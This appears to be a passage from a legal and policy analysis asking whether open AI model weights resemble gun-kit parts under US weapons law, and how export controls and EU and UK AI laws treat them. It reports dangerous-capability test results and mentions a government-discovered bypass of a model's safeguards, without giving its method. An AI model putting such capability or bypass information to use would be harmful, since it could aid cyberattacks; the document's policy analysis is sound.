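But these tests only assess written answers. A person who wants to make a biological weapon still has to obtain the organism and the equipment, and do careful physical work. OpenAI's tests included questions about practical laboratory knowledge, but nobody had to carry out an experiment. Wallace and colleagues describe most of their tests as harmless stand-ins for the difficult steps. Even on one of these, finding errors in laboratory procedures, the biology version of gpt-oss fell short of their benchmark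 for human experts. A high score might mean that a beginner with the model could cause serious harm, or only that the beginner would have good written instructions.

A cyberattack needs no special materials, and the AI system can carry it out itself. The doubt here is how well the tests represent real targets. In the simulated network, the model starts with access, a route to the goal always exists, nobody is defending the system, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. NIST concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. Such an attack could badly damage a company, and many people could run it at once. It would still be much less serious than shutting down a power grid, which these tests did not examine.

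### ATF's factors applied to weights

The table applies six of ATF's factors to the work of turning released weights into a running AI system.

| Factor | What a user needs | Does it point towards "readily"? |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes for a small model, and probably an afternoon for Mistral Large 4 | Yes |
| Ease | A few clicks or commands, with occasional workarounds | Yes |
| Expertise | Little for a laptop model, some experience with servers for the largest, and specialist skill for serious further training | Yes, unless the model needs further training |
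| Equipment | A laptop for a small model, and a large desktop or a data-centre server for Mistral Large 4 | Yes for small models, less clearly for large ones |
| Availability of other parts | Public running code, existing agent software and rentable hardware | Yes |
| Expense | Nothing beyond the laptop for a small model, about $129 an hour for the largest, and a million dollars or more for the attacker OpenAI imagined | Yes for small models, and no for expensive further training |

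Equipment is the hardest factor to judge. ATF treats a need for specialised machinery as a sign that a gun kit cannot be readily finished. A server with eight advanced GPUs is specialised, but a user can rent one for a day for about $3,100 without knowing how to build or maintain it. That is too expensive for a casual troublemaker but affordable for an organised criminal group.

The factors also conflict, because the models that are easiest to set up are generally the least capable, and the ones that worry governments need the most hardware. Compression narrows this difference by reducing the hardware a model needs, so that Mistral Large 4 can fit on a desktop computer, but it also reduces accuracy somewhat. A rule that relied only on ease of assembly would therefore apply most clearly to small models that can do little harm.

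All of these answers assume that the finished article is an AI system. If it is instead a weapon that can kill large numbers of people, the availability of the missing parts weighs against treating the weights as a kit, because a download site does not supply pathogens, explosives or a laboratory.

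## Do model weights meet the destructive-device test?

Model weights do not meet the federal definition of a destructive device, and neither does a complete AI system. The definition's parts clause applies only if a person could assemble one of the weapons in the first two categories, and neither category includes anything like an AI system. Whether a file can be a part and how quickly someone can set up a model therefore have little bearing on the result.

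### The statute as written

Suppose a prosecutor brings a charge over a laptop, a weights file and the program that runs it. If the court accepts that a file can be a part, the three items are a combination of parts, and the owner could have them working within minutes. The charge still fails because the working system isn't a destructive device under either of the definition's first two limbs. In the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *United States Code* (2023), the first limb opens with the words "any explosive, incendiary, or poison gas", which apply to the catch-all "similar device" as well as to bombs and grenades. A prosecutor therefore can't use the catch-all for software, even if it does as much damage as a bomb. The second limb requires a barrel, which none of the three items has.

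If the owner has asked the model how to build a bomb, his chat history may help prove what he meant to do with any explosive material he has, but the weights are still not part of the bomb. A model that runs inside a weapon, such as one that steers an explosive drone, comes closer to meeting the test, because an installed copy might well be a component of the drone. But the drone would normally be a destructive device even without the model, because of its explosive charge.

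The definition of an ordinary gun doesn't help the prosecutor either, because it requires a weapon that uses an explosive to fire a projectile. In *VanDerStok*, the U.S. Supreme Court read "weapon" to mean an instrument of combat, which excludes industrial tools, even those that fire projectiles.

Lawyers looking for federal powers over AI have mostly focused on laws other than the destructive-device statute. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concluded that a robust system for tracking and licensing the most advanced models would almost certainly need new legislation. The existing laws it found most promising include the Defense Production Act and the export rules.

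### A parts clause for AI systems

A legislature could solve the problem by defining a new finished article and then copying the parts clause. Nobody seems to have proposed this, or to have compared weights in print with kit parts or a receiver. The closest comparisons, such as those by MacCarthy and Open Source Defense, are with whole guns. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* quotes a slogan that supporters of open models adapted from the gun debate, "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". *On the Generation and Mitigation of Harmful Geometry in Image-to-3D Models* (2026) discusses both receivers and AI, but it is about whether a model will reproduce a receiver's shape.

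The draft below is therefore original, as are the verdicts on it, and no court has tested either.

> 1. A "dangerous AI system" is an AI system that can break into a defended company network and shut it down without human direction, as measured by a test the government publishes.
> 2. The term includes any combination of parts, such as weights, tooling and hardware, that is designed or intended for making such a system, if a person could readily assemble one from those parts.
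> 3. The term does not include a system that nobody has designed or redesigned for use in attacks.
> 4. Nobody may make, possess or transfer a dangerous AI system without a licence. Transferring a system includes giving it away.

Paragraph 1 names a cyberattack because an AI system can carry one out by itself. Paragraphs 2 and 3 follow the parts clause and the exemption for non-weapons as closely as the subject allows.

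The main change from the original is that paragraph 1 identifies the finished article by its performance, whereas a grenade can be identified without testing it. Security firms that attack their clients' networks with permission want AI systems that can do exactly what paragraph 1 describes. Without paragraph 3, those firms would need a licence, as would everyone running a sufficiently good general-purpose model.

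Britain has enacted a comparable offence for a much narrower harm. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" made or adapted for creating sexual images of children. A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service, so it doesn't matter whether a file is a part. The offence also requires no combination of parts and has no assembly test. Section 72 did not take effect when the Act became law. Section 99, a similar offence covering tools that fake intimate images of people, came into force on June 29, 2026.

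### A general-purpose model published alone

Suppose a company's general-purpose model passes the government's test, and the company publishes only the weights. It holds a full combination on its own computers but gives the public much less. A prosecutor could argue that even this release is a combination, because a release usually includes a description of the model's structure. Nobel and colleagues explain that the complete model consists of the weights, that structure and a set of standing instructions. The prosecutor could then rely on the Ninth Circuit's ruling about Kirkland's missing batteries and argue that anyone can easily get the tooling and hardware.

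The clause would still require proof of purpose. The company designed the model for general work and wants people to use it that way. It surely knows that some people will misuse it, but knowing this is different from intending it. The clause therefore does not apply to the release.

The complete system on the company's own computers meets the test, so the company depends on the exemption in paragraph 3. The First Circuit treats the exclusions in the destructive-device statute as affirmative defences. If courts read paragraph 3 the same way, a prosecutor could charge the company without first disproving its innocent design, and the company would have to raise that design as a defence. A careful drafter would make design for attacks an element of the crime, which the government has to prove.

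The clause also needs a rule about knowledge. Under the National Firearms Act, a defendant must know of the features that make his weapon illegal. If a legislature copied that rule too, a company could protect itself by never testing its models for hacking ability. Section 72 deals with this by making the accused prove both that he did not know what the thing was and that he had no reason to suspect it.

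### A model fine-tuned for a harmful task

If somebody fine-tunes the same model to attack networks and publishes the result, the exemption no longer applies, because the model has been "redesigned" for attack. Fine-tuning required hardware and software, so that person held a full combination and broke the law before publishing anything. The original company has still done nothing that the clause prohibits.

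The published file is harder to deal with because it is one part, and a literal copy of the parts clause doesn't cover someone who supplies only one part. That is a poor result, because a model fine-tuned for attacks is closer to a weapon than anything the original company released. The machine-gun definition avoids this gap by covering a single part designed "solely and exclusively" for conversion. A legislature worried about malicious fine-tuning would do better to copy those words or follow the British approach of regulating the "thing" itself.

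Anyone who downloads the file and has a suitable computer would hold a combination designed for attacks. As with a dismantled grenade, what they planned to do with it would not matter. This would be hard on researchers. OpenAI trained deliberately dangerous versions of gpt-oss for its safety tests. Those versions were too weak to meet paragraph 1, but a company that did the same with a stronger model would need a licence. The British government saw a similar problem with illegal image generators, and its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a power to let approved organisations possess them for testing.

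The factsheet also says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", because it targets offenders who optimise models to produce the illegal images. Parliament could draw that distinction fairly easily because there is no lawful demand for a tool specialised in such images. The distinction is harder to draw for hacking, because someone might train a model to find and exploit flaws for security testers, who use it with permission. Under the Seventh Circuit's approach in *Johnson*, a court would then have to consider what the person who had the model meant to do with it.

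### Weights sold with tooling for the task

This case most resembles a gun kit. The seller holds a combination, and the attack tooling shows what the weights are for, even if the weights are general-purpose. A suggestive product name or advertisement would be further evidence, as "Buy Build Shoot" was for the pistol kit. If the weights run on an ordinary laptop, the missing hardware is like the missing batteries in Kirkland. If they need a rented server, a jury would have to decide whether the buyer could get one quickly and easily. A seller whose tooling is useful only for attacks could not defend himself by saying he had no plans to attack anyone.

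If the tooling also suits security testers, intent would matter again, and the original parts clause does not specify whose intent counts. Courts have mostly looked at the intent of the person charged with having the parts. That approach would protect a seller who believes his customers are security firms, but not a customer who bought the same package to extort a hospital. A seller who knows of the extortion plan is in much the same position as Posnjak, who heard his buyer's plans for the dynamite, and the appeals courts have disagreed about cases like his.

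The seller might try to avoid the clause by renting out access to the system instead of selling files. His customers would then hold no parts, but he would need a licence because he would possess a finished system redesigned for attacks.

### A user who has everything and plans an attack

The last case involves a user with general-purpose weights, ordinary agent software, a suitable computer and a plan to shut down a company's network. He holds every part, and on the Fourth Circuit's view of dynamite, his intent turns these ordinary goods into a prohibited combination. The system must also be capable enough to meet the test, so a user with a harmful plan but a weak model would not be covered.

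A law that copied the destructive-device definition could treat a user's separate parts more strictly than the system he assembles from them. His intent can bring the separate parts within paragraph 2, but the assembled system is a general-purpose one that nobody designed for attacks, so he can claim the exemption. Judge Browning objected to a similar result in the dynamite cases. A prosecutor might answer that the user redesigned the system by writing attack instructions for it, but that argument is weaker if he only typed a request into a standard program. The legislature could solve this by denying the exemption to anyone who intends to use the system in an attack.

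The machine-gun definition covers parts "in the possession or under the control of a person". If the draft borrowed the words about control, a user who rented a server could not escape it by arguing that the hardware belonged to a cloud company.

The clause does not make the publisher of the weights responsible for this user's plans. Dries Buytaert, founder of the web-publishing project Drupal, argues for a similar division of responsibility in *Responsibility follows control*. He says developers should answer for training and release, product builders for what their systems are allowed to do, and users for deliberate misuse.

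| Case | Who holds a combination? | Whose purpose counts? | Does the clause apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model published alone | The publisher, on its own computers | The publisher's | No |
| Model fine-tuned for attacks | The person who fine-tuned it, and anyone equipped to run it | Nobody's, if the model is useful only for attacks | Yes to holding a working set, but not to supplying the file alone |
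| Weights sold with attack tooling | The seller, and then the buyer | Nobody's if the package is useful only for attacks, and otherwise that of the person charged | Yes, if the missing hardware is easy to get |
| User with all the parts who plans an attack | The user | The user's | Probably, and certainly if the exemption excludes people who intend an attack |

### Are weights like a receiver?

People who want to restrict open-weight releases would dislike the first verdict because it leaves out the company that made everything else possible. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes Nevo and colleagues on why the weights matter so much. Weights are the product of computing power, processed data and improved training methods, and someone who steals them can sometimes use the full model "at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it". A developer that publishes its weights gives everyone the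 same access a thief would get.

Watford's opinion in Kirkland's case treated the explosive as a necessary part of the combination, but did not suggest that it was enough by itself. A defendant could lack the batteries but not the explosive. Weights are a bit like the explosive, since anyone who can pay can get the software and hardware. This reasoning would help to convict a user who had weights and lacked only a common program, but it would not make one published file a combination.

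A receiver counts as a firearm by itself, so it is a more useful comparison for supporters. European Union law also puts receivers under the same rules as complete firearms. ATF has long treated a silencer's outer tube as its frame or receiver for serial-number purposes. If a new statute authorized it, an agency could presumably treat weights as the equivalent of a receiver in an AI system.

Receivers are convenient to regulate because a gun ordinarily has only one, whereas people can copy one weights file into any number of AI systems. Scarcity and expense are not what make receivers special. Polymer80, for example, made its frames out of plastic.

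By that standard, the advanced chip is a better candidate. It is a physical object that a manufacturer can number and count, and Nobel and his co-authors report that a few companies dominate its design and production. *The Open-Weight Paradox* compares weights to encryption, which people can copy, rather than to the centrifuges used to enrich uranium, and for that reason recommends moving oversight towards hardware. The best counterargument is that the same chip can run a harmless model or a dangerous one. The weights determine which it runs, so a legislature concerned about dangerous capabilities has a reason to regulate weights even though chips are easier to count.

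The scarcity argument also has a weakness. Just Security points out that a foreign adversary can benefit from a model without having the weights, since it may be able to get what it wants through a public website or a developer's interface. Supporters can reply that the company running a closed model can watch for this and cut the user off. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says it would be "irresponsible" to release weights capable of creating weapons of mass destruction, partly because open models are difficult to monitor.

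That position is easier to defend than the receiver comparison, but it leads to a different law, one that depends on what the model can do regardless of what the publisher designed or intended it for. If a legislature adopted such a law for cyberattacks, it would prohibit the release in the first case, but only by removing the design-or-intent requirement that protects people who have ordinary goods from the parts clause.

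### Lawful use, purpose and two heaps

Opponents of a parts rule can point to the many beneficial uses of open models. Nobel and his co-authors mention AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins and speeds up drug discovery, and Wildbook, which conservationists use to recognise individual animals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", according to SiliconANGLE.

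Supporters can reasonably reply that dynamite has many good uses too. Amodei's praise also covers only models without dangerous capabilities, and he wants safety testing for sufficiently powerful models, open or closed. But courts allow for dynamite's lawful uses by considering each holder's purpose. Because a publisher makes one decision for every future user, a rule against publication can't separate the conservationist from the extortionist the way a rule against malicious possession can.

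The publisher's strongest defence under the draft clause is that it neither designed the weights as a weapon nor intended harm, but a legislature could weaken that defence. Under Section 99, a person makes or supplies a tool for the prohibited use if a reasonable person would think so, considering all the circumstances. The accused then has a defence if he proves that he took "all reasonable steps" to prevent the misuse. A similar rule for open weights would focus less on the publisher's intent and more on what it did about the risk.

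Opponents would ask what steps a publisher could take to qualify for the defence. Filtering the training data might count for biology, but it is poorly suited to hacking. If no other safeguard survives release, the defence would not help publishers, and the law would effectively ban capable open models.

Justice Gorsuch's problem of the heap is worse for weights than for gun kits, because the legislature has to set two thresholds. It must decide how complete the set of parts must be, as with gun kits, and also how capable the finished system must be. An official test can at least express capability as a number, so on that question the draft might give a developer more warning than ATF gives the seller of a half-finished frame.

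However, the number can change while the file stays the same. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that improvements after release can make a system much more capable than the original safety tests showed. A model could fail the government's test on the day of publication and pass it a year later because somebody else wrote better agent software. A box of gun parts might also become easier to finish if someone invented a better tool, but the seller could stop selling it. Nobody can close an open-weight model after its release, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes. The fairest solution is probably to judge the publisher by the best tooling available on the release date, and a later user by what that user's own system can do. Supporters would object, with some justification, that this leaves a dangerous model in circulation and nobody responsible for publishing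 it.

### If weights are a finished product

Both sides of this argument assume that weights are an ingredient of something else. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in a table of release options, instead likens open-weight models to proprietary desktop software, which people can download and run on their own machines. A word processor is a finished product even though the buyer needs a computer to run it. On this view, a developer who publishes weights has delivered the whole product, so the parts clause is not the relevant provision.

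A word processor contains its own instructions, while weights need a separate program to run them. This objection matters less for a user whose desktop app downloads the weights and the running code together. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) also argues that copying weights is "not like copying the entirety of a computer program", but because the training process sets the values without direct human authorship. This is a good point about copyright, but it does not show that the file is incomplete, any more than a machine-made hammer is incomplete because no craftsman shaped it.

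The finished-product view fits a small model that runs in an ordinary app better than one that needs a server and an agent to do anything dangerous. A legislature could still apply that view to both by defining the prohibited article as a file, as Section 72 in effect allows.

This would make the law stricter. A prosecutor would no longer need to prove that the defendant had a combination of parts or that assembly was easy. The person who published the fine-tuned attack model would be transferring a prohibited article, which would close the gap in the second case. The owner's intent would also be irrelevant in many cases, as it is for a finished grenade.

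The release of the general-purpose model would then remain lawful without a licence only because of the exemption for things not designed as weapons. If the legislature left that exemption out, the publisher would need a licence to release the model, and every hospital or student would need one to keep a copy.

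## Why do export controls exempt published weights?

US export law can require a company to get a licence before it sends a file to an engineer abroad, but require nothing if the company posts the same file on a public website. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the relevant rules, the Export Administration Regulations. They cover goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use something. They also treat revealing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export".

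### What "published" means

Unclassified technology or software counts as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", according to *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online text of the regulation. Ways to make it available include libraries, subscriptions open to anyone, conferences open to the interested public and public websites. A researcher may also send an unpublished paper, dataset or algorithm to foreign reviewers, as long as the intention is to make it public if they accept it.

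Published technology falls outside the regulations. This protects it more than a licence exception would, because many of BIS's powers apply only to items that are "subject to" the regulations.

Weights on a public download site fit the definition well, although the licence could matter. The MIT licence, which some Chinese developers use, lets anyone copy a model and pass it on. Meta's condition for the largest companies restricts using Llama more than sharing it, so Llama probably qualifies too. Weights would not qualify if the developer made every user promise to keep the file private.

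A practical reason for the exclusion is that an export licence is a decision about a particular recipient, and refusing him achieves nothing if he can get the same information from a library. This explains why controls end after publication, but not why the government lets the owner publish. For that, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech.

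The exclusion has two exceptions. The first is published encryption software, which stays under control unless it meets certain conditions, one of which concerns its source code. The second is software or technology for producing a firearm, frame or receiver, which remains controlled even after someone posts it online if it is in an electronic format "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. BIS added the second exception in January 2020, while the government was moving many ordinary guns from the State Department's control list to its own. A court injunction delayed the transfer of some of the technology and software until 2021, when BIS gave notice in *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* that the injunction was no longer in force.

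The gun-file exception is the closest thing in export law to a parts clause for files. It depends on the file's purpose and on how little work it takes before a machine can use it. Model weights would often pass the second test, since a public program can load them in minutes, but a general-purpose model fails the purpose test.

### What the AI Diffusion Rule controlled

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put model weights on its control list for the first time in January 2025. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created entry 4E091 for them. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Components have the letter A and software has D, so BIS was treating weights as technical information rather than as a part or a program.

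The bureau justified the control by citing intelligence assessments that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A common estimate of a model's training operations is six times its parameters times its training tokens. For the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives about 3.8 × 10^25, so the model would have been below the threshold even if Meta had kept it closed.

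A company needed a licence to send covered weights to almost any country. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* (2025) explains that BIS would generally presume it should refuse the application.

The entry expressly excluded any model whose weights were published, as § 734.7 defines the term. The exclusion wasn't strictly necessary, because published technology was already outside the regulations, but it removed any doubt about model weights, which the regulations had never mentioned. The department explained that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". NTIA had reached a similar position in 2024, when it found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that time or to conclude that they would never be appropriate.

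This is a weaker commitment than the general exclusion, because it rests on the department's assessment of the risks of open weights, which the department could revisit. The general exclusion keeps a library book outside export control whatever the balance of risks.

Two further exclusions followed from the first. One covered closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, because an adversary would have no reason to steal a model when a better one was free. As open models improved, more closed models would have become exempt. Sharma (2026) writes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that independent measures put Kimi K3 within one generation of the American frontier. If BIS had been enforcing the rule, the release of Kimi K3's weights would presumably have exempted many American closed models.

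The other exclusion covered fine-tuned versions of published models. If a company trained a published model further and kept the new weights private, § 734.7 did not exempt them. BIS exempted them anyway if the extra training was small. Lawyers who summarised the rule gave the limit as 10^25 operations or 10 per cent of the training operations, whichever was higher. The first figure is about a quarter of the number Meta used to train Llama 3.1, and ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. A company could therefore have trained a published model for a dangerous task and sent the result privately to a foreign customer without needing a licence under 4E091.

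### What happened to the rule

Companies did not have to comply until May 15, 2025. On May 13, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

In May 2026, GAO, the agency that audits the government for Congress, found that Commerce had started to rescind the rule but had not finished. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, although some legal commentary describes it as already rescinded. Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked GAO whether the announcement was a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO found that the planned rescission was not yet final enough to review, but that the non-enforcement instruction did count as a rule. Commerce had not submitted that instruction to Congress.

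None of this changes the answer for a developer deciding whether to publish. The 2025 rule excluded published weights, and in August 2026 the only exceptions in § 734.7 were still for encryption and gun files. The status of closed weights is less certain. The government enforces no entry that names them, but Commerce can use its general powers against a single company, and did so in June 2026.

### The order to Anthropic

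The order that led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came in an "is informed" letter. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS can use such a letter to impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without public comment. BIS had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. In a demonstration Anthropic had seen, the model found a few minor, known software flaws, which the company argued other public models could find without a bypass. The government considered the problem much more serious. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the method made a cyber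 weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a second letter, dated June 26, that let "certain trusted partners," their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 but did not relax the requirement for Fable 5. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), a Foreign Policy In Focus commentary, says Commerce lifted the controls nearly three weeks after the first letter, once Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards. According to the commentary, Commerce reversed course because customers could get comparable capabilities elsewhere.

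People who want the government to be able to stop dangerous releases also disliked the method. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result a licensing regime without a formal testing process or agreed thresholds. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a clear statutory process, but that it had not used one here.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

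Fable 5's customers sent requests to Anthropic's computers and received answers, but they never received the model's weights. The order therefore depended on treating access to a model as an export of the model.

Much of the dispute is about the word "release". Under *§ 734.15 Release*, a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, a company releases technology when a foreign person's inspection of an item "reveals" it, or when the company and the foreign person exchange it in speech or writing. The Harvard essay argues that a chatbot user sees none of the model's weights, structure or source code. It adds that BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release.

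Past practice also favours Anthropic. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using cloud software remotely is not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on those opinions. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use. Congress would have little reason to pass such a law if BIS already had that power, although legislators sometimes write laws just to settle a doubt.

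Commerce could answer that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation, in which a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. The Harvard essay responds by comparing this to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to the source code, yet giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States is not a deemed export. This is a fair reply for users in the United States but a weaker one for users abroad, because the exclusion of object code applies only to deemed exports.

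Rozenshtein raises a better argument for the government: some of the models' answers may themselves be controlled technology. If information is necessary for developing or using a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks, it does not obviously matter whether an engineer or a model wrote it. Just Security has likewise argued that model outputs can fall under export controls regardless of how the law treats weights. This argument avoids the dispute about release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But it supports a control on particular answers, while the letter covered both models entirely. The letter also did not identify which controlled items the models were needed for. One of the regulations it cited concerns military-intelligence users in a limited group of countries, while the order applied to foreigners from all countries.

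The Harvard essay suggests that the published exclusion might have protected Anthropic too, because Fable 5 was so widely available. The argument seems weak because nobody outside the company could copy the model, but the government's own theory makes it more plausible. If giving someone access to a chatbot releases the technology inside it, then Anthropic had released that technology to hundreds of millions of people, which starts to look like publication. Commerce would probably reply that Anthropic's safeguards and terms of use were restrictions, and that may be enough to defeat the argument.

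Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export control because they are the actual technology. Oddly, though, the controls stop applying to the weights once their owner publishes them.

### Restricted access and free downloads

The day after Anthropic received the letter, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under an MIT licence. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Z.ai advertised it as a model that any business could download and run on its own hardware. Foreigners could keep a copy of GLM-5.2 for good, but they could not use Fable 5, even through a service that Anthropic monitored and could cut off.

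The contrast is more reasonable than it sounds. Britain's AI Security Institute found GLM-5.2 several months behind the best closed models at hacking, so Commerce was restricting the more dangerous product. American export law would also have little power over a Chinese company's model, even without the exclusion for published material.

If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 on June 11, the regulation behind the letter would not have covered them, because it applies only to items subject to the export rules, and published weights are not. Commerce would have had to rely on a separate statutory power over emerging technology, or change the regulation, while people around the world made copies. Publishing the weights would have given Anthropic the most protection from the order, even though it is the one form of release that nobody can monitor or withdraw.

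### How the file was shared, and what it is for

Unlike the weapons exemptions, which mostly depend on what a thing is for, the published exclusion depends on how the owner shared it. The export rules stop applying to a model fine-tuned to attack networks as soon as its maker publishes it, just as they do for a model that predicts protein shapes.

Export controls and weapons law suit different harms. Export controls traditionally protect an advantage that depends on others not having something, such as a chip design. Publication destroys that advantage, leaving nothing to protect. Weapons law deals with objects that become more dangerous as more people have them. Weights can do harm in both ways. A licence rule that stops at publication is at least coherent for a government worried about a rival army, but if the worry is thousands of criminals, control matters most at publication. Regulators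 seem to have already accepted this second argument for one kind of file, since they made an exception for gun files.

Export law considers purpose for ordinary components. Many entries on the control list cover a finished item and any component "specially designed" for it, which § 772.1 of the regulations defines in two steps. The first step includes any part, component or software for use in or with a listed item, and anything whose development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance that the list describes.

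The second step releases parts and software that have ordinary uses. Screws, bolts and springs are released whatever machine they go into. A part is also released if it does the same job, in an equivalent form, as one in a product that is already in production and is unlisted or only lightly controlled. The third way a part can be released is if its developer meant it from the start for both controlled and ordinary products, or for general use with no particular product in mind. The exporter needs documents from the time of development to prove that intent.

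The test resembles the Seventh Circuit's approach to bomb parts in *Johnson*, except that a buyer's plans cannot make an ordinary bolt "specially designed". Export law deals with the buyer separately, through rules on end uses and end users.

If BIS regarded weights as software, a general-purpose model would easily pass the second step, though a model trained to operate a listed hacking tool probably would not. But 4E091 classed weights as technology, to which the second step does not apply. Many technology entries cover only what is "required" for a controlled item, meaning the portion peculiarly responsible for its controlled performance. That would be hard to say of a model that also writes poetry and school reports. The AI Diffusion Rule avoided this difficulty by listing weights directly and measuring them by the number of operations used in training, so a developer's purpose hardly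 mattered.

| Rule | What decides whether weights are exempt | Would a model fine-tuned for attacks be exempt once its maker posts it? |
|---|---|---|
| Published exclusion | How the owner shared them | Yes |
| "Specially designed" test, if it applied to weights and stood alone | What the developer built them for | No, if that was a listed item |
| Destructive-device exemption, if a legislature copied it for AI | Whether anyone designed or redesigned them for attacks | No |
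| Gun-file exception, if BIS extended it to attack models | What they are for, and whether a machine can use them as they are | No, if they are ready to run |

The option in the last row would require the smallest change to existing law. BIS could add a paragraph to § 734.7 for weights that are trained for a listed harmful purpose and ready to load. This change would not affect general-purpose releases, so it would not satisfy people who think those releases are the main danger.

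### Where export controls could still act

In his September 2026 article, Khawam accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. He argues that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". Existing powers offer several possible chokepoints.

Chips are the most established target for controls, because export rules already restrict advanced chips and the largest open models need servers full of them. Cloud computing is another target. In the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a "red flag" warning companies that rent out computing power to be suspicious when certain foreign-based customers wanted help training a model covered by 4E091. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS firmer authority over such remote use if it became law. Hardware controls can slow the training of the next model and make the current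 one harder to run at scale, but they do little about small models or people who already own the machines.

Graylin and Rosenwasser doubt that denial works even there. They write that three years of chip restrictions narrowed the gap between American and Chinese models and may have pushed Chinese companies to build cheaper systems and give them away. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. Those figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because people also choose models on price. In the British and American tests of hacking ability, Kimi K3 was still clearly behind the best closed models.

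A government can also act against the developer. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) thought in July that the Trump administration was certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may supply to listed companies. A listing could cut a developer off from American chips and software, but it would not remove weights the developer had already published.

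Uren also reported that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so such a rule could affect future releases more than any American one, provided it applied before the developer posted the weights.

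## How do AI laws in Europe, Britain and US states treat weights on their own?

Whether a weights file is a "part" mostly doesn't matter under laws written for AI, because they regulate the model itself. The European Union and three US states focus on models trained with a lot of computing power, whatever their makers built them for. Britain has written an offence that depends on what a model is for, and it treats some models much as weapons law treats a grenade.

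### A component with duties of its own

The EU's AI Act distinguishes models from systems. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles, describes a model as an essential component of an AI system but not a system on its own. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* explains that a model becomes a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The European Commission says AI agents will typically count as systems because they usually have some form of interface.

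Most of the Act concerns systems, including its bans on certain practices and its rules for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. These provisions don't apply to a bare weights file. But the Act's chapter on general-purpose models applies to a developer that puts a model on the market, even if nobody has built a system from it.

That chapter still applies when a company gives its model away. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a company places a model on the market by supplying it as part of its business, even if it charges nothing. The National Firearms Act treats gifts of weapons similarly.

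Article 25(4) of the Act treats general-purpose models differently from other components. A company that builds a high-risk system must have written agreements with its suppliers to get the information and technical help it needs to comply. People who publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, presumably because the author of a free software library cannot negotiate with every company that uses it. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models, although the European Commission's *Recital 103* page includes them among free and open-source AI components.

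So European law singles out one component, the model, for separate treatment, as American gun law does with the frame or receiver, but for different reasons. In guidelines on the model rules, the European Commission (2025) points out that general-purpose models can do many tasks and go into many kinds of system, and that the builders of those systems need to understand the models. Having many ordinary uses tends to protect an object from regulation under weapons law, but it is the reason the AI Act regulates the model.

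Narrow models can therefore fall outside the chapter even when training them takes a lot of computing power. The Commission's examples of models that aren't general-purpose include ones trained only to transcribe speech, play chess or model the weather, each using 10^24 operations. That is ten times the computing power at which the guidelines would normally treat a language model as general-purpose.

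### What open models are excused from

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

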